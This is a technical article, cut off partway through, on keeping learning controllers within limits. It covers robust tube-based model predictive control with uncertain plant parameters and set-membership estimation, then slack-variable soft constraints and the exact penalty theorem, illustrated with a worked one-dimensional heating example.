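# Robust Model Predictive Control and Soft Constraints as Ways to Keep Learning Controllers Safe

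## What it means to keep constraints while a controller learns

Safe learning control, a field within control engineering and machine learning, studies controllers that improve from data while keeping a machine within limits, such as the temperature of a room, the speed of a motor or the distance between a robot arm and a person. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, described a literature that had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years. Much of the underlying progress came from games and simulations, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. On a real machine, it can break the equipment or injure someone. One remedy is to plan cautiously enough that the machine never exceeds its limits, provided the engineer has correctly bounded the uncertainty about the machine. Another is to allow the controller to exceed the limits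 but penalize it for doing so.

### The plant and its controllers

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state x collects the quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. Its input u is whatever the controller can set, such as a voltage or a valve opening. Time runs in steps, and from one step to the next the state follows a rule

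x⁺ = f(x, u, w, θ),

where x⁺ is the next state, w is a disturbance and θ stands for the plant parameters. Mesbah, Wabersich and colleagues, in *Fusion of Machine Learning and MPC under Uncertainty*, separate disturbances from plant parameters by how they behave over time. A disturbance such as wind can take a new value at every step, whereas a plant parameter such as a mass or a spring constant stays fixed, even if nobody knows its value. Data can therefore pin down a mass, but not the next gust. A constraint is a condition g(x, u) ≤ 0 on state and input. A constraint violation is a moment at which the real plant fails that condition, whatever the controller had predicted.

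Model predictive control (MPC) chooses inputs by planning. At every step the controller measures the state and uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimises

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + J_f(x_N),

where ℓ is the cost of one step and J_f is a cost on the state at the end of the plan. All predicted states and inputs must satisfy the constraints. The last state must usually lie in a terminal set, inside which a known simple controller can keep the plant within its limits for ever. The controller applies only u₀, measures again and solves the whole problem afresh. This replanning corrects some prediction errors. Plain MPC, however, relies on a nominal model, a single best guess that ignores uncertainty, and Mesbah and colleagues caution that replanning may not be enough when model errors or disturbances are large.

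In reinforcement learning (RL), the controller, called the policy, is a function whose adjustable numbers, often the weights of a neural network, are the controller parameters. The learner tries inputs, records the resulting transitions and costs, and adjusts the controller parameters to lower the expected sum of future costs. Papers often write θ for both controller parameters and plant parameters, which can be confusing because learning changes the former but can only estimate the latter. Many RL methods need no model of the plant, but they need a great deal of data, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantees for them.

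*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of MPC and RL as nearly complementary. Engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and a good model exists, and RL where they can generate plenty of training data. Reiter and colleagues sort combinations of the two by the role MPC plays. MPC can be the expert whose control inputs a policy learns to copy, or it can be part of the policy, with learning adjusting the parameters of the planning problem. It can also supply the value of a state, meaning the expected cost from that state onwards.

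### Why limits are harder to keep during learning

Engineers can test a finished controller before they switch it on and then leave it unchanged, but a learning controller keeps changing while it runs. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes ordinary safe RL, which requires the final policy to be safe, from safe exploration, which requires every intermediate policy to be safe too. Each update to the controller's parameters produces a new policy, and the old policy's good record does not show that the new one is safe.

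The learner also has to explore by sometimes departing from the best input it has found so far, since otherwise it never discovers a better one. A common method picks an input at random with some small probability. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated cart that learns to swing up and balance a pole. Its performance fluctuates strongly during training and at times gets worse. They then restrict the cart's position to between −1 and 2.4 and add a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous input with a nearby safe one. With the filter in place throughout training, the cart stays within its limits and reaches high scores after fewer interactions. Safety and learning speed therefore need not conflict, although the filter requires a prediction of the next state, which the learner alone does not. In their lecture *RL and MPC*, Gros and Zanon (2021) call it a poor idea to add arbitrary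 random disturbances to the policy's input.

A learning controller knows least about the plant when it starts, so its exploration must be most restricted then. Yang and colleagues point out that safe exploration is almost impossible without a model, because the learner can discover that a transition is unsafe only by making it. They therefore assume a rough prior model that gives, for each state and input, a set of possible next states that includes the true one. The learner may collect data only in the region where it can be sure of staying within the limits, and wider sets make this region smaller. As more data improve the model, the region grows.

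In simulations with *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark suite for robot learning, most of the difference in constraint violations between two methods appeared early in training. MPC with a learned model needed far fewer training examples to reduce its violations than PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, with an added safety layer. After training, the two kept the constraints about equally well.

Schoellig and colleagues point out that satisfying the constraints now does not ensure that the plant can satisfy them later. This is true even with a perfect model. For example, a car can be in its lane and short of a wall but already moving too fast to stop in time. Gros and Zanon therefore define a safe input as one after which the plant can still satisfy the constraints at all future times. They note that computing the set of such inputs is as hard as solving the full optimal control problem by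 dynamic programming.

A learner can make its mistakes in simulation if an accurate simulator exists. Yang and colleagues observe that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have one, so a policy trained in simulation still encounters uncertainty when it keeps learning on the real system.

### Four strengths of guarantee

In this literature, "safe" refers to guarantees of very different strength. The strongest is the robust guarantee, which requires g(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step for every plant parameter in a given set and every disturbance in a given set. It doesn't use probabilities, but it depends on the sets containing the true plant parameters and the disturbances that occur. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a closely related formulation in which the constraint must hold at every step with probability one. Researchers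 adopt this formulation when they want safety during learning, for uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

A probabilistic guarantee promises that the limit holds with a stated probability, and it matters a good deal what the probability refers to. Brunke and colleagues define it for each step separately. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps is free of violations with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The joint version bounds the probability of any violation in the whole run. Wachi and colleagues describe that version as hard to solve directly, and some researchers replace it by a stricter condition, using the inequality

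P(at least one violation) ≤ E(number of violations).

The right-hand side leads to a limit on the expected total. The designer assigns a cost c ≥ 0 to violations and requires that the expected sum of c over a run not exceed a threshold d. RL researchers call a control problem with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process. A small threshold also limits how many runs contain a violation. By the inequality, if the expected number of violations is at most 0.05, at least 95% of runs contain none. A threshold of 5 gives no such guarantee, because the plant may violate its limits five times in every run, or 500 times in one run out of a hundred. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on RL with hard constraints, objects that any positive threshold permits some violations and introduces an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. Because c is never negative, a designer who wants to rule out violations entirely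 must set d = 0.

A guarantee after convergence promises freedom from violations only once learning has done its work. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) contains a precise result of this type. Its algorithm returns a zero-violation policy within ε of the best performance after a number of learning episodes that grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

S·A·H⁵ / (ε²ζ²),

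where S and A are the numbers of states and inputs, H is the length of an episode and ζ measures how much room the constraints leave. Halving ζ quadruples the number of episodes, and doubling H multiplies it by 32. The zero applies to the policy that comes out at the end, not to the episodes spent finding it. It also pays to check what "violation" means in such theorems. In a constrained Markov decision process the constraint is normally a limit on an expected total, so a zero-violation policy can still take the plant outside its limits now and then.

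A guarantee on the average violation over training is weaker still. According to the review of earlier work in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), methods that adjust the penalty for violations as they learn typically have this kind of guarantee. If ten policies exceed a limit by 9 units each and ninety later ones stay 1 unit below it, the average excess is zero.

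### Planning for the worst case or pricing violations

Robust MPC solves the same planning problem as ordinary MPC but accepts a plan only if the constraints hold for every plant parameter and every disturbance in the given sets. In practice, the controller plans with a nominal model and limits stricter than the real ones. The margin leaves room for a tube, a sequence of sets that contains every trajectory the uncertainty allows. New data can shrink the parameter set and therefore the margin. The controller is conservative because it gives up performance to guard against cases that do not occur. Brunke and colleagues say that planning for the worst case usually yields poor performance, which is their main reason for wanting to add learning.

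The other weak point is where the sets come from. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, point out that no finite data set can guarantee that a bounded set contains all future transitions unless the engineer adds assumptions about the plant. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) similarly criticizes existing schemes that start from a given uncertainty set, because someone has to justify that set from prior knowledge or finite data. A robust guarantee therefore depends on the set containing all future transitions, which data from the machine alone cannot establish.

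Soft constraints start from the opposite end. In MPC, the designer replaces g(x, u) ≤ 0 by g(x, u) ≤ s, where the slack variable s ≥ 0 is the planned amount of violation, and adds a price to the cost. Schoellig and colleagues give a typical form,

J + λ₁‖s‖₁ + λ₂‖s‖₂²,

in which J is the original cost, the linear term charges for every unit of slack and the quadratic term weighs most heavily on large violations. One motive is practical. After an unexpected disturbance a planning problem with hard constraints may have no solution, which leaves the controller without an input to apply, whereas slack keeps the problem solvable. If λ₁ is high enough, the penalty is exact in convex problems: the plan uses slack only when it has to. But slack is a quantity in the plan. With a wrong model, a plan with zero slack can still end in a violation.

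In RL the designer adds a penalty for constraint violations to the learning objective, either with a fixed weight or through a Lagrangian learner, which adjusts the weight during training until the expected total violation meets its limit. Neither variant requires a model or bounds on the uncertainty. According to Zanon and Gros, the resulting policy tends not to violate the constraints, but typically without a strict guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the standard objection that safety is not merely another reward term, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable during training, and a smooth penalty may not capture it. The objection is weaker where a small violation does little harm, as in heating. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) treats a building's comfort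 range both as a hard limit and as a weighted penalty.

### A one-dimensional example

A plant with a single state is enough to make the choice concrete:

x⁺ = x + b·u + w, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.05.

Here x can represent a temperature on a scale where −1 and 1 are the permitted extremes, u the heating or cooling power, and w the effect of the weather. The plant parameter b is the effect of one unit of power. Its true value is 0.9, but the controller is given only the range [0.8, 1.2], and its nominal model uses b = 1. The plant is at x = 0.8, and the controller's objective favors a large u. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (Köhler, Andina and colleagues, 2019) studies linear plants with constant unknown parameters in a known set, a bounded disturbance, and limits on state and input. This example is a one-dimensional case.

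The example does not have the problem of the car that can no longer stop, because from any state within the limits, the input u = −x brings the next state to within 0.25 of zero for every allowed b and w. The remaining question is how far to trust the model.

Suppose the controller treats its guess as exact and ignores w. It predicts x⁺ = 0.8 + u, so the largest input that seems permissible is u = 0.2. On the real plant, x⁺ = 0.98 + w, which is over the limit whenever w exceeds 0.02. If all possible values of w are equally likely, that happens 30% of the time, and the expected overshoot is 0.0045. The input u = 0.2 therefore fails a robust guarantee. For this one step, it meets a probabilistic guarantee of 70% but not one of 95%, and it meets a limit of 0.005 on the expected overshoot. A guarantee after convergence does not apply yet, because learning has only begun.

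These figures depend on the true b, which the controller does not have. If b were 1.2, the same input would break the limit 90% of the time, with an expected overshoot of about 0.04. Trying u = 0.2 once might not narrow the range of possible values for b. The disturbance can shift the observed change by up to 0.05 in either direction, so a single step is consistent with a range of b values of width 0.1/|u|. For u = 0.2 the width is 0.5, which is wider than the controller's initial range of 0.4.

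## Proofs for robust MPC with uncertain plant parameters

At x = 0.8 in the example, where the nominal controller chose u = 0.2, a robust controller must choose an input that keeps x ≤ 1 for every allowed b and w. The worst case is b = 1.2 with w = 0.05, which gives the condition 0.8 + 1.2u + 0.05 ≤ 1. The largest safe input is therefore 0.15/1.2 = 0.125.

A real controller plans many steps ahead, usually with several states and several unknown plant parameters, so it cannot check every possible trajectory individually. Köhler and colleagues enclose all the trajectories in a tube and describe its size at each step with a single number. They prove that the plant then always stays within its limits if the engineer's bounds on the plant parameters and the disturbance are correct and the first planning problem has a solution.

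### Building the uncertainty into the plan

Their plant is linear,

x⁺ = A(θ)x + B(θ)u + w,

and its matrices are affine in the plant parameters:

A(θ) = A₀ + θ₁A₁ + … + θ_pA_p, and B(θ) = B₀ + θ₁B₁ + … + θ_pB_p.

The engineer knows the matrices A₀, A₁, B₀, B₁ and so on, but not the numbers θ₁, …, θ_p. A spring constant fits this form because the spring's force is proportional to it. The engineer also supplies a bounded set that contains every disturbance. The true plant parameters lie in a second set the engineer supplies, a hypercube with center θ̄ and side length η. In the example, the hypercube is the interval [0.8, 1.2], so θ̄ = 1 and η = 0.4. Because the matrices are affine in the parameters, the worst case for a given state and input lies at a corner of the hypercube, so the controller has to check only the 2^p corners.

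The input is u = Kx + v, where K is a fixed feedback gain that the engineer designs beforehand and v is a correction that the controller plans. The feedback counteracts each small deviation at the next step, which could otherwise add up with others over the length of the plan. The same K must stabilize every plant in the hypercube, and the proof of this must use a single quadratic function of the state for all of them. In the example, K = −1 works because it gives x⁺ = (1 − b)x + bv + w, where |1 − b| is at most 0.2.

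The tube has a fixed shape, a polytope of states x that satisfy Hᵢx ≤ 1 for each of its faces i. At step k of the plan, the controller places a copy of this polytope around the predicted state x̄ₖ and scales it by a number sₖ. The prediction uses the center θ̄. Since the controller measures the present state, s₀ = 0. After that the size follows the recursion

sₖ₊₁ = (ρ + ηL)·sₖ + d̄ + η·q(x̄ₖ, ūₖ),

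where ūₖ is the predicted input.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Factor by which the polytope shrinks in one step under the gain K, if the plant parameters are at the center θ̄ | 0 |
| η | Side length of the hypercube | 0.4 |
| L | Largest increase in the shrinking factor per unit of side length | 0.5 |
| d̄ | Largest disturbance, measured in units of the polytope | 0.05 |
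| q(x̄, ū) | Largest prediction error per unit of side length, at the planned state and input | \|ū\|/2 |

The last term of the recursion distinguishes parametric uncertainty from an ordinary disturbance. Unlike a gust of wind, whose strength does not depend on the controller, an error in b has an effect proportional to the input. A plan with smaller inputs therefore has a narrower tube.

To make room for the tube, the plan must satisfy a tightened version of each real limit Fⱼx + Gⱼu ≤ 1:

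Fⱼx̄ₖ + Gⱼūₖ + cⱼsₖ ≤ 1,

where cⱼ is the share of limit j that one unit of tube size uses up. At x = 0.8 the recursion gives s₁ = 0.05 + 0.2u around a predicted state of 0.8 + u, and the upper edge of the tube stays below 1 only if u ≤ 0.125, as before. If the controller applies u = 0.125 and plans v = 0 from then on, the tube runs through [0.85, 1], [−0.25, 0.25] and [−0.1, 0.1]. The second of these intervals is slightly too wide, since no fixed b can take the state above 0.24. The recursion allows b to change between steps, which a constant plant parameter cannot do.

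The last section of the tube must lie in a terminal set, where the feedback u = Kx alone keeps every limit. Köhler and colleagues show that a simple terminal set exists if

ρ + η₀L + c_max·d̄ ≤ 1,

where η₀ is the initial side length and c_max is the largest of the cⱼ. The terminal set is a copy of the polytope with size 1/c_max. In one step, the feedback multiplies this size by at most ρ + η₀L, and the disturbance adds d̄. The condition requires the result to fit inside the copy again. In the example, c_max = 1 and the sum is 0 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, far below 1.

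The margin can be much smaller. Köhler and colleagues also treat a mass on a damped spring that must hold a nonzero position. The uncertainty at that position adds a fourth term, and the sum becomes 0.75 + 0.036 + 0.146 + 0.058 = 0.99. With the same polytope, a disturbance bound one fifth larger would push the sum over 1, and the proof would no longer provide this terminal set. The engineer could try another polytope, but Köhler and colleagues know of no algorithm that searches specifically for one that meets the condition.

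### Shrinking the parameter set

Set-membership estimation uses each transition of the real plant to rule out some parameter values. A value of θ remains possible only if the difference between the observed next state and A(θ)x + B(θ)u lies within the disturbance set. Suppose the plant in the example starts at x = −0.5, receives u = 0.8 and moves to 0.24. The change of 0.74 equals 0.8b + w, so b must lie between 0.69/0.8 = 0.8625 and 0.79/0.8 = 0.9875. At x = 0.8, the largest safe input rises from 0.125 to 0.15/0.9875, or about 0.152. If b were known to be 0.9, the limit would be 0.167.

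With p > 1 plant parameters, each transition restricts their possible values to a polytope. The algorithm intersects the polytopes from a fixed number of recent transitions with the previous hypercube, then solves 2p linear programs to find the smallest and largest possible value of each parameter. These bounds form a box, which the algorithm encloses in a new hypercube. Using only recent transitions keeps the size of the computation constant, whereas the intersection of all past polytopes can gain faces indefinitely.

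The new hypercube must lie inside the old one, so the algorithm sometimes has to move its center. Suppose the old set for two plant parameters is the unit square, and the data confine the first to [0, 0.2] and the second to [0, 0.8]. The new square needs a side of 0.8 to contain this box. If it had the same center as the box, it would cover values of the first parameter from −0.3 to 0.5 and extend outside the old square. The algorithm therefore moves the center so that the new square covers [0, 0.8] in both directions. The controller then guards against values of the first parameter up to 0.8, although the data have ruled out everything above 0.2.

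The scheme also keeps a single best estimate of θ, which it uses only to predict costs. A poor estimate can make the controller choose an input with a high cost, but the tube still keeps that input safe. Since the constraints don't depend on this estimate, the engineer can replace the estimation method without changing the safety proof. The new method must still keep the estimate inside the hypercube, as the stability proof requires.

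### Why a safe plan remains available

The proof of recursive feasibility starts from a solvable planning problem at time t and constructs a solution for time t + 1. After the controller applies the first input of its plan, the proof takes the remaining corrections v₁, …, v_{N−1} and appends a zero, so the feedback K acts alone in the last step. It then checks that this candidate satisfies the new constraints.

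First, the real next state lies in the first section of the old tube. This step relies on the assumptions that the hypercube contains the true plant parameters, the disturbance stays within its bound, and the state measurement is correct.

The second step accounts for learning. New data move the center of the hypercube and therefore the predicted trajectory, so the new tube might then extend outside the old one. But because the new hypercube lies inside the old one, no coordinate of the center can move by more than half the reduction in side length. Köhler and colleagues show that the smaller side length narrows the tube by at least as much as the new center can shift it. The new tube therefore fits inside the old one, which already satisfied the tightened limits. The argument requires constant plant parameters, because old data might otherwise exclude the current values.

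The example shows both effects. Before the move from x = −0.5, the old plan predicted a state between −0.152 and 0.152 two steps ahead, with only the feedback acting at the second step. After the state reaches 0.24, the center of the interval for b moves from 1 to 0.925. This raises ρ from 0 to 0.075, but ηL falls from 0.2 to 0.0625. The new prediction for the same time step ranges from −0.047 to 0.083, well inside the old one.

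Finally, the candidate needs one more step at the end of the plan, which the terminal condition guarantees. This guarantee holds for every smaller hypercube because ρ + ηL cannot rise when the hypercube shrinks. Every later problem therefore has a solution. Since each plan starts from the measured state with s₀ = 0, the real state and input satisfy the limits at every step. The theorem also bounds the sum of squared states in terms of the initial state, the initial estimation error and the disturbances that occur.

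For the one-dimensional plant, planning one step ahead would be enough. The input 0.125 can take the plant exactly to x = 1, but from there u = −0.0625 is safe for every b. If b = 0.8, this input removes 0.05, which offsets the worst disturbance, and if b = 1.2, the state ends up no lower than 0.875. Planning one step ahead is not enough if the cooling is too weak. With |u| ≤ 0.05 and b = 0.8, the strongest cooling at x = 1 removes only 0.04, so a disturbance of 0.05 pushes the state to 1.01. The plant would then be like the car that can no longer stop, a situation the terminal set prevents.

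### If an assumption is false

Suppose that b is really 1.3, outside the assumed range. At x = 0.8 with u = 0.125, the next state is 0.9625 + w. It exceeds the limit whenever w is above 0.0375, which happens 12.5% of the time if all values of w are equally likely. No b in the assumed range is consistent with such an observation, so the parameter set becomes empty, but only once the violation has occurred. A larger input applied when the state is well inside its limits can reveal the error sooner. From x = −0.5 with u = 0.8, the data are inconsistent with the assumed range 80% of the time, while the state stays below 0.6.

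If the assumed disturbance bound is too small, the algorithm can permanently exclude the true parameter value. Let b be 0.9 again, and suppose the disturbance can reach ±0.08 but the engineer allowed for only ±0.05. If w = −0.08 during the move from −0.5, the plant lands at 0.14, and the algorithm concludes that b lies in [0.8, 0.8625], which excludes the true value. At x = 0.8 it now permits an input of 0.174, and the next state exceeds 1 whenever w is above about 0.043, even if the disturbance has returned to its assumed range. The algorithm never readmits an excluded value, because the proof of recursive feasibility relies on the set of possible values never growing.

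Plant parameters can also drift, for example as a machine wears. Köhler and colleagues allow for this if the engineer knows how far θ can move in one step. The algorithm then widens the range of θ inferred from old data by that amount for every step since. If b can change by 0.01 per step, the interval [0.8625, 0.9875] grows back to the whole initial range within 22 steps without new data, so the controller has to keep collecting data to retain any benefit from learning. Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, prove a similar result for a plant with known matrices and an unknown, slowly changing offset. Their terminal set must work for every offset in the original range, so learning never enlarges the set.

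Assuming a common feedback gain K limits the plants that the method can handle. For example, if x⁺ = 2x + bu with b anywhere in [0.5, 2], each value of b has a stabilizing gain, but no single gain works for all of them. With u = −kx, k must be above 2 when b = 0.5 and below 1.5 when b = 2. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) drops the requirement that one quadratic function prove stability for the whole set. Its controller recomputes the gain, the shape of the tube and the terminal set for each new estimate. The new planning problem may then have no solution, in which case the controller falls back on a robust plan that does not depend on learning.

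Dey and Bhasin's relaxation is more limited than it may seem. They treat the model error as part of the disturbance and assume a terminal set in which the gain for each estimate withstands the largest such error over the whole initial set. Such a gain keeps the state of every plant in the initial set inside that terminal set, so a common stabilizing gain must still exist. Their result therefore still does not cover the plant with b in [0.5, 2].

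In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020) show how to allow for sensor noise. The engineer must also bound this noise. The tube then starts from a set of possible states, and each transition rules out fewer plant parameters. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) retains recursive feasibility while replacing the full state measurement with an adaptive observer, an algorithm that estimates the state and the model together.

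### Caution produces little information

At x = 0.8, the robust controller can apply at most u = 0.125. If it applies this input and w is zero, the state rises by 0.1125. This observation is consistent with every b from 0.0625/0.125 = 0.5 to 0.1625/0.125 = 1.3. That interval covers the whole initial range, so the observation does not reduce the uncertainty about b that limited the input.

The disturbance can help. If w = −0.05 during the same step, the data rule out every b above 0.9. Set-membership estimation learns most when the disturbance comes close to one of its bounds, because only then can the data exclude values next to the true one. Lu and colleagues turn this observation into a rate of convergence. Their result requires persistent excitation, meaning that within every window of N steps the inputs and states vary enough to reveal all the plant parameters, by at least an amount β.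 If the algorithm keeps every transition, the probability that a wrong value at distance ε from the true θ survives t steps is at most

[1 − p(ε√(β/N))]^⌊t/N⌋,

where p(r) is a lower bound on the probability that the disturbance falls within r of any given point on the boundary of its set.

In the example, N can be 1 and β is u². Suppose all disturbances are equally likely, and consider the wrong value b = 0.8, which is 0.1 from the true one. Inputs of size 0.125 rule it out with a probability of 12.5% per step, so the chance that it remains possible after ten steps is 26%. Inputs of size 0.8 rule it out with a probability of 80% per step, which reduces that chance to about one in ten million. A controller can therefore learn faster by making its large moves where the limits allow them, as at x = −0.5, before it approaches a limit.

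The same analysis quantifies the effect of a disturbance bound that is too large. If real disturbances never exceed 0.03 but the engineer allowed for 0.05, the parameter set stops shrinking when its ends are 0.02/|u| from the true b. That distance is 0.025 for inputs of size 0.8 and 0.16 for inputs of size 0.125. The limits remain safe, but some of the conservatism persists however long the controller runs. Lu and colleagues also prove convergence for parameter sets of fixed shape, although the guaranteed rate is slower because all N disturbances in a window must fall close to the boundary.

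Some designs make the controller explore deliberately:

- Hernandez and Trodden (2018), in *Stabilizing predictive control with persistence of excitation for constrained linear systems*, divide the input into two parts. One part excites the plant, and a tube controller regulates the plant while treating that excitation as a further uncertainty.
- Lu and Cannon (2022), in *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation*, test sampled predictions to enforce enough excitation, while the constraints still hold robustly.
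- Lu and colleagues subtract a reward γβ from the planning cost, where γ is a weight that the engineer chooses. A fixed minimum for β can leave the problem without a solution, but a reward cannot.

None of these designs lets the controller exceed its limits in order to learn. The reward does not ensure that the real plant receives enough excitation, and the stability proof covers the reward only if the controller sets γ to zero after a finite time. The reward also had a modest effect in a simulation by Lu and colleagues, where the parameter set shrank to 16.6% of its initial size after 100 steps with the reward and to 18.3% without it.

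A controller can explore randomly and keep its robust guarantee if its plan leaves room for the random inputs. The controller in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* adds a small random signal to every input and tightens the constraints to allow for it. In the example, a random signal of up to 0.05 would lower the largest planned input at x = 0.8 from 0.125 to 0.075. This addresses the safety side of Gros and Zanon's objection to arbitrary random inputs, but the tighter constraints restrict the plan at every step, including steps where the exploration yields nothing.

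### Other tubes and other parameter sets

Köhler and colleagues designed their scheme to need less computation than one by Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer, also from 2019, which uses homothetic tubes. The sections of a homothetic tube are also scaled copies of one polytope, but the controller chooses each copy's center and scale freely as part of the planning problem. It also tracks the effect of the uncertainty at every vertex of the polytope, whereas Köhler and colleagues use the precomputed numbers ρ, L and d̄. This makes the tube tighter but the optimization problem much larger. In one example from Köhler and colleagues, the simpler tube was about 16% wider at the end of the plan, but the problem had 30 variables instead of 18,173.

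Lu and colleagues give the controller even more freedom. The tube's faces have fixed directions, but each can move on its own, so the tube can grow in one direction and not in another. Their parameter sets are also polytopes with fixed face directions, so they can become narrow along one plant parameter while staying wide along another. The controller recomputes the terminal constraints with the current parameter set, and the terminal set grows as the controller learns. In the scheme of Lorenzen and colleagues, the engineer computes the terminal set beforehand and it stays fixed.

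This freedom also shortens the proof of recursive feasibility. A tube that contains all trajectories for a large parameter set also contains them for any smaller set inside it. The proof can therefore reuse the old tube, shifted by one step, and repeat its last section. Köhler and colleagues cannot reuse the tube this way because theirs has to follow the prediction made with the current center. Their argument is more complicated and works only if the parameter set keeps its shape, so they use a hypercube even where the data would support a narrower box. They call the extension to boxes an open problem. *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) later allowed more general parameter sets, for nonlinear plants.

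The simpler tube also scales poorly with the number of unknown plant parameters, p. It adds N·r·2^p inequalities to the planning problem, where N is the length of the plan and r is the number of faces of the polytope. The spring example has N = 14, r = 18 and p = 2, which gives 1,008 inequalities. With ten unknown parameters, there would be more than 258,000. The method therefore takes little computation only if the engineer can reduce the uncertainty to a few parameters.

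Other work changes the estimation method or the class of plants. In *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for A Class of Constrained Linear Systems*, Zhang and Shi (2019) obtain the uncertainty set from recursive least squares, which updates an estimate with each new measurement. They prove that the set never grows, as recursive feasibility requires. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) extends the hypercube update to nonlinear plants.

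In *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022) consider a linear plant with an unknown nonlinear term, such as the effect of wind on a drone. A common approach treats the whole term as a bounded disturbance, which ignores what the controller has learned about its value in a given state. Sinha and colleagues instead estimate the term and use the input to cancel the part that the input can reach. Robust MPC then has to cover only the rest, so the tube is narrower. The input limits still apply, so any input used for cancellation is unavailable for steering.

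### Guarantees without a known parameter set

All these proofs start from a set that contains the true plant parameters. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* constructs the first set from data rather than taking it as given. The engineer runs the plant with a bounded exploratory controller, fits the matrices A and B by regularized least squares, and computes a radius around the estimate. With enough data, the true matrices lie within this radius at all later times simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it requires about four times as much data. The controller intersects each new set with the previous one and plans with a homothetic tube.

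In exchange, the guarantee becomes a joint probabilistic one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every planning problem after deployment has a solution and the plant stays within its limits. Otherwise, the true matrices may lie outside the set, and later intersections cannot add them back.

The disturbances must still be independent, with a known bound and a known minimum variance. The first planning problem must have a solution, and the engineer needs a common stabilizing gain and a terminal set for the first parameter set. Computing a valid radius also requires some prior knowledge of the plant, at least an upper bound on the norm of the true parameter matrix, because that norm appears in the formula for the radius. The norm's influence fades as data accumulate.

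The exploratory phase is the larger gap in the guarantee for a controller that learns on a real machine. The proof assumes that the states stay bounded during this phase, but does not ensure that they stay within the limits. For an unstable plant, the proposed remedy is to collect many short runs, resetting the plant between them. The guarantee against violations begins only after this phase, when the controller has already done much of its learning.

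Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints*, go further by requiring no known parameter set, stabilizing controller or terminal set, and by allowing unbounded disturbances. Their controller switches between MPC and a simpler rule that drives the predicted state to zero as fast as the input limits permit. It always respects the input limits, and with high probability the state settles in a region whose size depends on the noise. The result assumes that the plant does not amplify its own state and that the engineer knows a lower bound on how strongly the input can influence the state. The theorem does not include state limits, and with unbounded disturbances it could not guarantee them at every step, because a single large disturbance can push the plant past any limit.

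## Proofs for slack variables in predictive control

Robust MPC is guaranteed to have a safe plan only while the disturbances and plant parameters stay within the engineer's bounds. Suppose that cooling is weak in the one-dimensional example, with |u| ≤ 0.05, and that a disturbance far above the assumed bound pushes the state to 1.1, above the limit of 1. The nominal model has b = 1, so even the strongest cooling lowers the next predicted state only to 1.05. No plan satisfies x ≤ 1 at the next step, so the planning problem has no solution and the controller has no input to apply.

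Errors in the model or in the estimated state can have the same effect. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes such failures as expected when a linear model controls a nonlinear plant. With hard constraints, the engineer must either have an auxiliary controller that can take over or drop the limits for part of the plan until the problem becomes solvable. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, warn that dropping the limits can lead to large violations because the engineer cannot tune their size.

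### The softened problem

With a linear price λ on slack, the controller minimises

J + λ · Σ sₖⱼ, subject to gⱼ(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ sₖⱼ and sₖⱼ ≥ 0,

where J is again the original cost and sₖⱼ is the slack on limit j at step k. Because slack costs money, so to speak, the controller never plans more of it than it needs. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) derives this for an upper limit on the concentration of a chemical product, where the slack equals the predicted excess if there is one and zero otherwise. In the weak-cooling case, a controller with a high enough price plans u = −0.05 with a slack of 0.05.

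Engineers usually soften only the limits on the state. Input limits remain hard because, for example, a valve cannot open past fully open. Zeilinger and colleagues add that some state limits are also physical or critical for safety, while others are specifications that the plant may exceed for a short time. Violating a critical limit can still cause harm even if the controller treats that limit as soft.

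### The exact penalty theorem

A controller with soft constraints might exceed a limit it could have met because doing so improves its objective. The exact penalty theorem gives a penalty weight that rules this out in the plan. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) applied the theorem to MPC in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, a year after Scokaert and Rawlings had studied planning problems without a solution.

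The threshold for the price comes from the Lagrange multipliers of the hard-constrained problem. The multiplier μᵢ of a limit is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost falls when the engineer relaxes that limit slightly. Let V(s) be the lowest cost J when the limits are relaxed by fixed amounts s. If the problem is convex, each further unit of relaxation saves at most as much as the one before, so

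V(s) ≥ V(0) − Σ μᵢsᵢ.

Adding the price of the slack to both sides gives

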